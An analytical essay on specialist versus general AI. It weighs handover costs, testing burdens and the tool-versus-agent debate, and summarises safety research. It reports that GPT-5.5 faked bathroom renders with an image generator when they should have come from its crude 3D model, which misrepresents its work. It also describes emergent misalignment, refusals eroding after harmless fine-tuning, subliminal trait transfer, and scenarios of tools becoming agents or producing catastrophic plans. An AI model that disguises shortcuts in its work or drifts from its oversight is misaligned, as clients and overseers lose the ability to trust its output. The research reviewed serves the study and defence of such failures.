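Chatbots often use a separate small model for simple jobs, such as deciding whether to search the web or writing a title for the conversation. That model has to process the whole conversation again. *DeepSeek-V4* describes moving these jobs into the main model, which can reuse the processing it has already done. Users wait less for the first words of an answer, and DeepSeek has one fewer model to maintain.

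Passing on conclusions without the reasoning behind them also wastes work. DeepSeek used to discard its model's reasoning partway through a job. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that this made the model work through the entire problem again each time it used a tool, so the company changed its software to keep the reasoning between tool calls. A letter writer that receives only "$13,000" has a similar problem, but it may not have the documents it would need to redo the work.

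These losses can outweigh a specialist's advantage in skill. Suppose each of three specialists does its own step correctly 95% of the time, and each of the two handovers includes everything necessary 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the whole job succeeds 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. A general model that does each step correctly 93% of the time, with no handovers, succeeds 0.93³, or 80%, of the time. The specialists do better only if each handover is at least 97% reliable.

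A company with thousands of late deliveries under one standard contract could reach that level. Someone who knows the contract would design a form with fields for the daily rate, the cap, each kind of excluded day and the notice deadline. A specialist would fill in the form, an ordinary program would do the arithmetic, and the letter would follow a template. For a single dispute, designing the form would be most of the work, so it makes more sense to give the whole job to a general model and let it use a calculator.

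## Does a new specialist stay within its task, and what testing does it need?

Drexler saw narrowness as a safety advantage. A system that can do only one thing has fewer ways to go wrong, and testers can examine it before release. But every new specialist needs its own testing, while the developer of a general system can spread much of that work over many tasks. A specialist also isn't necessarily narrow. Many retain most of their base model's abilities, and training on one task sometimes changes how a model behaves on others.

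### The argument from optimization

In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler argued that the harder developers optimize a system for a bounded task, the less it can do outside that task, just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. Abilities outside the task use computing, so training that penalizes computing should remove them. The parts of an AI development system would then have no computing to spare for plans such as world domination. The argument applies to tasks limited in space, time and scope, and only if training also penalizes resource use and side effects.

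Drexler also suggested restricting a model's size and the information it receives. His most extreme design is a "learning kernel", the shortest program that can still learn a wide range of tasks, from translation to spacecraft design. Competition to shorten the program would remove geography, history and nearly all other knowledge of the world, leaving the program no basis for harmful plans. Developers would then add only the knowledge each task required.

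In the online discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai objected that a bounded service can still produce a dangerous result. For example, a planning service asked for a way to cure cancer might return a plan that causes human extinction. Shah replied that a danger in the plan seems easier to find and fix than one in the planner's goals, though he couldn't say exactly why. His answer depends on somebody checking the plan before anyone carries it out.

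A specialist adapted from a general model keeps the general model's other abilities without extra training or computing. This is a bigger problem today for the optimization argument, which assumes that extra abilities take resources to keep. PayPal's training rewarded correct answers about debt calls but didn't penalize an ability to write poems. The model also stayed the same size, so removing that ability would have saved no computing.

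### What remains underneath

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacks an ability removes the ability. They trained a small language model that knew English and Korean to imitate a model that had seen only English, until their outputs were almost identical. They also trained a model that started from random weights to imitate the same English-only model. Then they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The originally bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

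Fine-tuning had therefore hidden the Korean without removing it. An adapter leaves the original weights in place, so it is unlikely to remove more than fine-tuning does. Distillation does better only if the student model starts without the unwanted ability. Many student models have already had broad training, as DeepSeek's small Qwen and Llama models had.

Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise that damages the weights with random noise and then repairs them by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained without the unwanted data, and took 60–80% as much computing to produce. For a model like PayPal's, that would still be most of the computing used in a very large training run.

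Training a narrow model from the start can be difficult too, because a narrow skill can depend on broader training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to say whether a set of 16 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. When training also included the four 4-digit problems that make up the 16-digit one, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-digit problem. None of 40 learned it when trained on that problem alone. The researchers call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

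They then cut down a one-billion-weight Llama model to make it specialize in Python code. After some retraining, models with parts removed at random did about as well as models without the parts that seemed least important for Python. This suggests the original model has no separate Python section that developers can keep while discarding the rest. The researchers didn't measure what else the smaller models could still do.

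### Keeping a specialist on its subject

Developers can try to stop a model from using any extra abilities that remain. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to make small models refuse everything outside a few permitted kinds of task. A model given only an instruction in the prompt refused 42% of unfamiliar kinds of request when it was permitted classification and text generation, and 28% when it was permitted mathematics and programming. Circuit breakers, which train the model to disrupt its own internal representation of unwanted requests, raised these figures to 79% and 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the examples covered many kinds of unwanted request. Current models probably follow prompt instructions better than these older ones.

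Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a mathematical guarantee. A general model writes an answer, and a small "guide" model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, calculates how likely it would be to write the same thing. Let L be the general model's probability for the answer, G the guide's, and N the number of tokens. The system accepts the answer only if log₂(L/G) is at most kN, where k is a limit the company chooses. If it makes up to T attempts, then for any prompt whatsoever:

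probability of giving that answer ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G

The bound holds even against malicious prompts because the guide isn't given the prompt. Suppose the general model assigns each token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while the guide assigns each token 0.05 if the answer is on-topic and 0.01 if it is off-topic. With k = 2, the system accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the off-topic one. For a 20-token off-topic answer and one attempt, the bound is about 10⁻²⁸.

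In one test, on Shakespeare's plays, the guide had only 34 million weights. This method applies Drexler's limits on size and content to the guide, so the system doing the work can stay broad. However, the bound applies to each answer separately, and there are enormously many possible off-topic answers. It also doesn't prevent mistakes within the subject, such as passing a debt-collection call that broke the rules. For a checker like PayPal's, it would be simpler to have software accept only listed values in most fields, so that little besides the written feedback could go off topic.

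### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this even if the new examples are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most were LoRA versions trained on 1,600 examples. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests. The compliance rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions.

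The type of training data made a large difference. Refusals weakened in 81 of the 90 versions trained on general instructions or programming requests, but in only three of the 48 trained on school mathematics or medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B, the model PayPal adapted, originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. Its compliance rose to 34–59% after LoRA training on general instructions or programming, and to 54–84% after full fine-tuning on them. It stayed below 2% after LoRA training on mathematics or medicine. This is reassuring for a specialist with a narrow, fixed task, but the three exceptions show that such training can still weaken refusals. All three were versions of one model trained on school mathematics, and their compliance rose by 23 to 35 percentage points.

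Harmful compliance also varied by up to 26 points when the researchers repeated the same training with different random settings. A company therefore can't test one specialist and assume that another made in the same way is safe.

The damaged models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had fitted a probe, a simple statistical test that uses this activity to tell the two apart. The same probe still worked on all 138 versions when applied at the end of the request. It began to miss harmful requests only when applied just before the answer. One probe could therefore screen requests for many specialists built on the same base model.

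Another remedy is to prune the model before fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 0.04 after harmless fine-tuning if it was pruned first, compared with 0.30 if it was not. The reduction was smaller for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, from 0.22 to 0.15.

### Broad effects of narrow training

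In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not have this effect.

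The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it was 20% on eight questions selected because they had produced interesting behaviour and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on 12 downloadable models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Small specialists may therefore be less at risk, at least from bad code. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a stronger effect from incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. A company that trains a specialist on old customer advice should check that the advice was correct.

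Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance. However, when they used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of one of the two consistently affected models behaved much like the fully trained version.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with other remedies. When they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of standard questions. When they asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 22% for a model whose training data was one-fifth insecure code. Further training on good examples also left misalignment that did not show up on standard questions. The bad behaviour remained on requests that resembled the training data, as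 a specialist's everyday requests do.

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues first showed this "subliminal learning" in 2025. In the basic experiment, as described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and collect its answers to unrelated questions. A student model trained on those answers can acquire the trait.

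*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured subliminal learning in five models. The researchers told a teacher model to favour a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any mention of the animal. After training on 7,500 of these lists, student models became three percentage points more likely on average to name that animal as their favourite. The increase was nine points for the largest Qwen model and about zero for the smallest. When the teacher wrote worked mathematics solutions instead of numbers, the average increase was 3.3 points.

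Penalizing the student for moving away from its original behaviour early in training reduced these figures to 0.2 and 0.9 points. On average, the students kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics, although one model lost about seven points of it.

Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. A company that distils a Llama student from an OpenAI teacher is therefore less exposed than one that uses the same Llama model for both, though transfer between different models can happen when the questions are broad. Reading the training data is not enough to detect it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard audits would miss the signal, but that the adjustments the data causes during training may reveal it.

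### Testing a specialist made in minutes

A specialist that answers freely written requests needs at least the following tests:

| Test | Problem it can reveal | How far software can do it |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the task, including near misses | Wrong answers | Software can score the answers, but people must decide what is correct |
| Requests just outside the task | Confident answers where the specialist should decline | A general model can write and grade most of them |
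| Harmful requests, compared with the base model | Weakened refusals | Almost entirely |
| Unrelated questions, some in the format of the training data | Emergent misalignment | Mostly, with people checking a sample |
| Internal activity, compared with the base model | Traits that nobody thought to ask about | Partly, with research tools |

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. It also detected a model's preference for cats acquired through subliminal learning. The method found few or no traces of broader chat training, so it works best for narrow specialists.

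Automated grading works better for some questions than for others. Cao and colleagues had two AI judges decide whether LoRA answers complied with harmful requests, and the judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score answers for general alignment, and those judges agreed only moderately.

The automated tests can be quick. Cao and colleagues' 288 harmful requests and Schreiber and Goldstein's 720 sample answers make about 1,000 answers, which take under two minutes at two seconds each with 20 running at once. But labelling 600 test calls at 15 minutes each takes 150 hours, so a company without labelled calls might wait weeks before it could trust a new adapter, even one generated instantly.

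A specialist that passes every test may still fail in use. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such tests, it could still fail 0.3% of the time, or 30 times a day at PayPal's volume. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

A specialist that can return only fixed verdicts, such as "pass" or "fail", on a company's own transcripts needs less testing. It can't give anyone bomb-making instructions, so the company can concentrate on whether the verdicts are correct.

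### One general model and a thousand specialists

Suppose an organisation has N tasks. Testing accuracy on one task costs U, testing a specialist for unwanted behaviour costs S, and testing the general model for unwanted behaviour costs G. The totals are:

general model: G + NU

specialists: G + NU + NS

G appears in both because the specialists' base model also needs testing. The specialists' extra cost is NS. If automated tests cost $10 per specialist, testing a thousand specialists adds $10,000. If each also needs eight hours of someone's time at $40 an hour, that adds another $320,000.

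Mistakes in testing add to the work. Suppose 1% of the thousand specialists are faulty, and the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones but also flag 2% of the good ones. The tests will find nine of the ten faulty specialists, and the tenth will go into service. They will also raise about 20 false alarms, which people will have to investigate.

An organisation can reduce this burden by using one base model and one set of automated tests for all its specialists. Testing a sample of adapters from a hypernetwork would show how often it produces bad ones, but wouldn't establish that any particular adapter is safe. According to Shah's summary, Drexler's proposal includes AI services that look for faults in new services. This could make S small, but the testing service would have to be able to detect wrong answers in each task.

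Specialists have an advantage once they are in use, because their weights change only when the owner retrains them. If a supplier replaces its general model, the organisation may have to repeat the accuracy tests for all thousand tasks, at a cost of NU. Replacing one specialist requires new tests for only one task.

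## Do tools that only advise lose out to agents?

A transcript checker that only returns verdicts can't ring a customer or change an account, however badly it misjudges a call. Restricting AI systems to advice therefore looks like an easy safety measure, and it would fit Drexler's picture of bounded services. The main objection is that competition will push people towards agents. Whether specialized systems would lose out too is a separate question.

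### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI in a 2012 essay criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligent agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reprints his main example, Google Maps. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program works to make the driver accept a route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

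In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can share the same first step, which is to calculate which action would most increase some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what the software does with the result, they can choose the version that advises. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in nearly all software, and he expected it to be possible in advanced general AI too.

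Displaying a plan doesn't make it safe to follow, since the person reading it may miss a serious drawback. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong adds that the AI itself is one of the most useful resources for carrying out a plan. For many goals, the best plan a very capable tool could find might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. To find such a plan, the tool must search very widely and take its own abilities into account. Google Maps wouldn't find one because it only searches for routes. But a general model that writes business plans could easily recommend handing the work to an AI agent, which is now ordinary business advice.

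### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools. The argument about usefulness is economic. People want to reach their destination rather than learn the route, and a tool that only gives directions still leaves them to drive.

Keeping a person in the loop also limits speed. Let h be the person's share of the total delay, and suppose the automated part becomes k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

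1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

However large k gets, the speedup can't exceed 1/h. If the person accounts for half the delay, even an instantaneous AI only doubles the speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where this limit would be a crippling disadvantage.

The speed argument for agents is strong when each human approval covers a small, quick decision, but weak when it covers a large piece of work. Suppose a compliance officer spends two minutes on each of PayPal's 10,000 daily transcripts, and the checker takes two seconds. Human review then accounts for over 98% of the total time, so a faster checker would make almost no difference. The reviews would also occupy about 42 people working eight-hour days. If officers read only the 2% of transcripts that look doubtful, one person could finish in under seven hours. By contrast, an AI system might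 spend an hour on a freelance project that a client can check in ten minutes. Removing the client's check would make that process only 1.17 times as fast.

A human reviewer can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As programs improved, people contributed less, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong move.

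Suppose an AI system gets a share a of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but also spoils a share f of the correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if

ac > (1 − a)f

Suppose a reviewer corrects 50% of the system's errors (c) and makes 1% of its correct answers wrong (f). Review then raises accuracy by about four percentage points if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but lowers it by half a point if the system is wrong 1% of the time. It breaks even at an error rate of about 2%.

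This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and they often aren't. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as a case where a process with few people in it went wrong. In such firms, people can struggle to identify the problem before the losses grow. A reviewer who prevents one disaster may justify many small delays.

### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at pure prediction, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Suppose a laboratory wants to find a material's melting point, which is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Finding it to within about a degree takes on the order of 1,000 tests if the laboratory picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range.

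To learn some skills, a system almost has to choose its own actions. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips for a system to learn from, but an arm that tries its best guess, observes the result and tries again can improve steadily. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

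However, much of what Gwern counts as action is not agency in Karnofsky's sense. The essay's examples include attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and software that adjusts the learning rate during training. PayPal's checker also uses attention, but it only returns information. These examples show that a system benefits from making internal choices, which it can do without acting in the world.

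AlphaGo also gives only limited support to the case for agents. It had to act during training, but only on a simulated board, and the finished program could just as well suggest moves to a human player. Developers can train a system as an agent and then sell it as a tool. Gwern's argument is strongest when the useful experiments happen outside a computer, as in chemistry, or when the system has to keep learning on the job.

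### Can an agent always act as a tool?

Gwern offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents never do worse. An agent can restrict itself to communicating, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match the tool where action doesn't help and beat it where action does. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and V(s) the value of the results of strategy s. Every strategy in T is also in A, so

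max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, which training may not find. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. The same reasoning would prove that a general system never does worse than a specialist, since it can always confine itself to one task, but small trained models beat GPT-5.4 at relation extraction. When data and computing are limited, having more options can make the best one harder to find.

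An agent's owner also has to bear the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a tool earns $10 a task after the company has paid someone to act on its advice. An agent earns $12 a task, but once in 1,000 tasks it makes a $5,000 mistake that the person would have caught. Those mistakes cost an average of $5 a task, which leaves $7, so the tool is the better choice. If the agent makes such a mistake only once in 5,000 tasks, it earns $11 and is the better choice. An agent can therefore lose this disadvantage as it becomes more reliable, but the company first has to pay for enough tests to learn how reliable it is.

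### Separate services and static data

Drexler's model offers a reply to the argument about intelligence. Rohin Shah, answering a reader who had raised Gwern's essay, explained that in this model separate services improve AI systems. A translation tool could benefit from a service that selects its training data and another that tunes its training, without controlling either. The experiments in which AI agents train small models fit this description, because the agent, rather than the finished specialist, picks the data. But this moves the agency into development without eliminating it. Shah sided with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

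The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, but he expects agents and tools to specialize in different work. He argues that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from training a large model to predict static data, which involves no action. By his estimate, this training took 99.9% of the computing behind GPT-3.5, and a light addition then turned the model into a chatbot.

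That model dates from 2022, and developers have made much more use of reinforcement learning since, as Xiaomi's team did for programming. The share of computing is also a poor measure of importance, because a last step that uses little of it can be what makes a model useful. If turning a predictor into an agent takes so little computing, any competitor can do it. Barak's point therefore weakens Gwern's claim about where intelligence comes from, but makes the economic pressure to build agents harder to resist.

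### Decisions that people keep

Drexler accepts the economic argument for what he calls tactical decisions. In missile guidance and financial trading, he expects competition to force people to hand over direct control because delay means losing. He thinks strategic decisions are different because quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose from a short list quickly. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike.

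Amdahl's law supports him here. If a company takes one day to choose its plan for the next 90, eliminating that day speeds up the whole process by about 1%.

Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that people will lose their roles once they add nothing. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice, or on the way another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. He expects the separate systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

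They disagree about whether companies would go that far. An AI adviser might forecast the effects of closing a factory better than any executive, but whether the profit justifies the lost jobs depends partly on what the owners want, and a better forecast doesn't settle that. Drexler also expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful forces them out. But an executive can keep the title and still approve every recommendation without much thought. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, which would make such careless approval more likely.

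### Why an agent might have to be general

A specialized system can also be an agent, as Waymo's car is, so pressure to build agents is not pressure to build general systems. A company that finds advice too slow can order a specialized system that acts instead of advising.

The case for a general agent depends on the further premise that open-ended action keeps running into unforeseen subtasks. When people use a tool, they handle these subtasks themselves. Google Maps doesn't have to cope with a flat tyre, because the driver can. An agent that replaces the person has to supply the general knowledge that the person brought to the job.

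Waiting for a new specialist does the most harm in this situation, because the job stops halfway. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and 1% of steps require an ability that the specialist lacks. On average, the job will stop twice. If each gap takes ten hours to fill, the job takes 20 hours longer. A general agent that is five seconds slower at every step adds about 17 minutes. The company cannot always order both new specialists at once, because the second gap may not appear until someone has filled the first.

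A short program or a generated adapter would remove nearly all of this delay, but the company would need a general model or a hypernetwork to produce it. Something also has to recognize that an ability is missing and combine the new ability with the old ones. Ngo argues that a system able to do this for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world.

How often gaps arise depends on the job. Checking transcripts rarely raises a new kind of subtask, while organising a product launch does so constantly. A company can also keep gaps rare by limiting what the agent handles and passing exceptions to a person.

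OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that over a quarter of what employees in business roles did with the company's Codex agent was engineering or coding, which is some evidence that work crosses the usual boundaries between roles. An agent restricted to typical business tasks would have been little help with the engineering and coding. But the employees may have wanted code from the start, so the figure doesn't show how often a job raises an unforeseen need.

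### The move to agents

People have adopted agents quickly since 2025, as Gwern's economic argument predicts. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study that compared use of the agent Codex with use of the chatbot ChatGPT. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's employees generated. Those employees are not typical workers, but the study also covered individual customers. The share of them who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

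Token counts can exaggerate the shift to agents. In data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents use nearly five times as many tokens as people do. But PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* adds that over 85% of the agents' tokens come from cached prompts, text that a model has already processed and reuses. Without those tokens, the agents' total would be smaller than the people's.

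AI companies have commercial reasons to encourage the shift from advisory tools to agents. Users want agents and investors are excited about them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tools still have uses, though. An agent can call a route planner or a transcript checker as part of a larger job, and people still ask chatbots for advice.

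People have also begun to give up approving each step. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code on most paid plans would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve individual actions. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands in tests than manual review did.

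Ngo predicted this, at least for small decisions. It also matches Drexler's prediction, because the user still chooses the job and can reject the result. Their forecasts differ only for strategic decisions, and a programming agent's permissions are not evidence about who will run companies.

### General agents on freelance work

The broadest test of agents on paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 freelance projects of 23 kinds, including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. On average, the professionals spent 28.9 hours on a project and charged $633.

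Three people compare the agent's work with a professional's. The agent succeeds if a majority decide that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. Each judgement takes about 11 minutes, so checking the work is quick compared with doing it, although real clients don't have a professional's version for comparison.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects. Many of the failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted files, drawings made of simple shapes, and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives those for November:

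| Date | Best agent | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score is about 99 of the 240 projects. Two other leading general models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on about 21%. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also made the conditions more favorable. The original budget was $30 a project, but by July, Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours. A second agent also criticized its work until it was good enough or the money ran out.

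These general agents rely heavily on specialized tools. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how agents in the original tests could call separate AI systems to generate images, speech and video. The July set-up gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. This fits Drexler's later view that versatile models would coordinate other systems. But other people had made all these tools before the projects arrived, so the agents' success provides little evidence about specialized systems built on request.

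Access to a tool doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it honestly. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that should have come from the 3D model. The 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, but someone had to open it to notice.

Automated review missed too many faults of this kind. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%. Human reviewers still add a great deal on projects like these, so Ngo's condition for removing them doesn't yet hold.

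The July results also bear on the premise about unforeseen subtasks. Agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time the professional had needed. It should have fallen if every extra hour of work carried the same risk of an unfamiliar subtask. Agents could finish some long jobs in minutes, such as digital art, but failed at some short ones, such as transcribing music. For general agents, the kind of ability a project requires seems to matter more than its length. Specialists have more gaps in their abilities, so the pattern could be different for them.

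Nobody has run the comparison between specialist and general agents that would settle this. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists only general agents. Manus, the early leader, came from a company that sells an agent. Its later version reached 2.9% and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%, but both are general. Waymo shows that a company can train a successful specialist agent for one valuable job. A fair test for office work would give each of the 23 kinds of project its own specialist, with the same tools and budget as the general agent. It would also include projects that cross categories and count the time taken to build any missing specialist.

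The index also excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which should be among those with the most unforeseen subtasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that agents can take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research, where they had to find the relevant background themselves. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. General agents therefore still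 have gaps of their own in this kind of work, which people have to fill.

Mazeika and colleagues make a longer-term argument for generality. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but they couldn't do the jobs those people moved on to. An AI system with general skills might learn the new jobs too. A fixed set of 240 existing projects can't test that prediction. A test would need jobs that didn't exist when developers trained the system, and a record of how long specialists and general agents each took to learn them.
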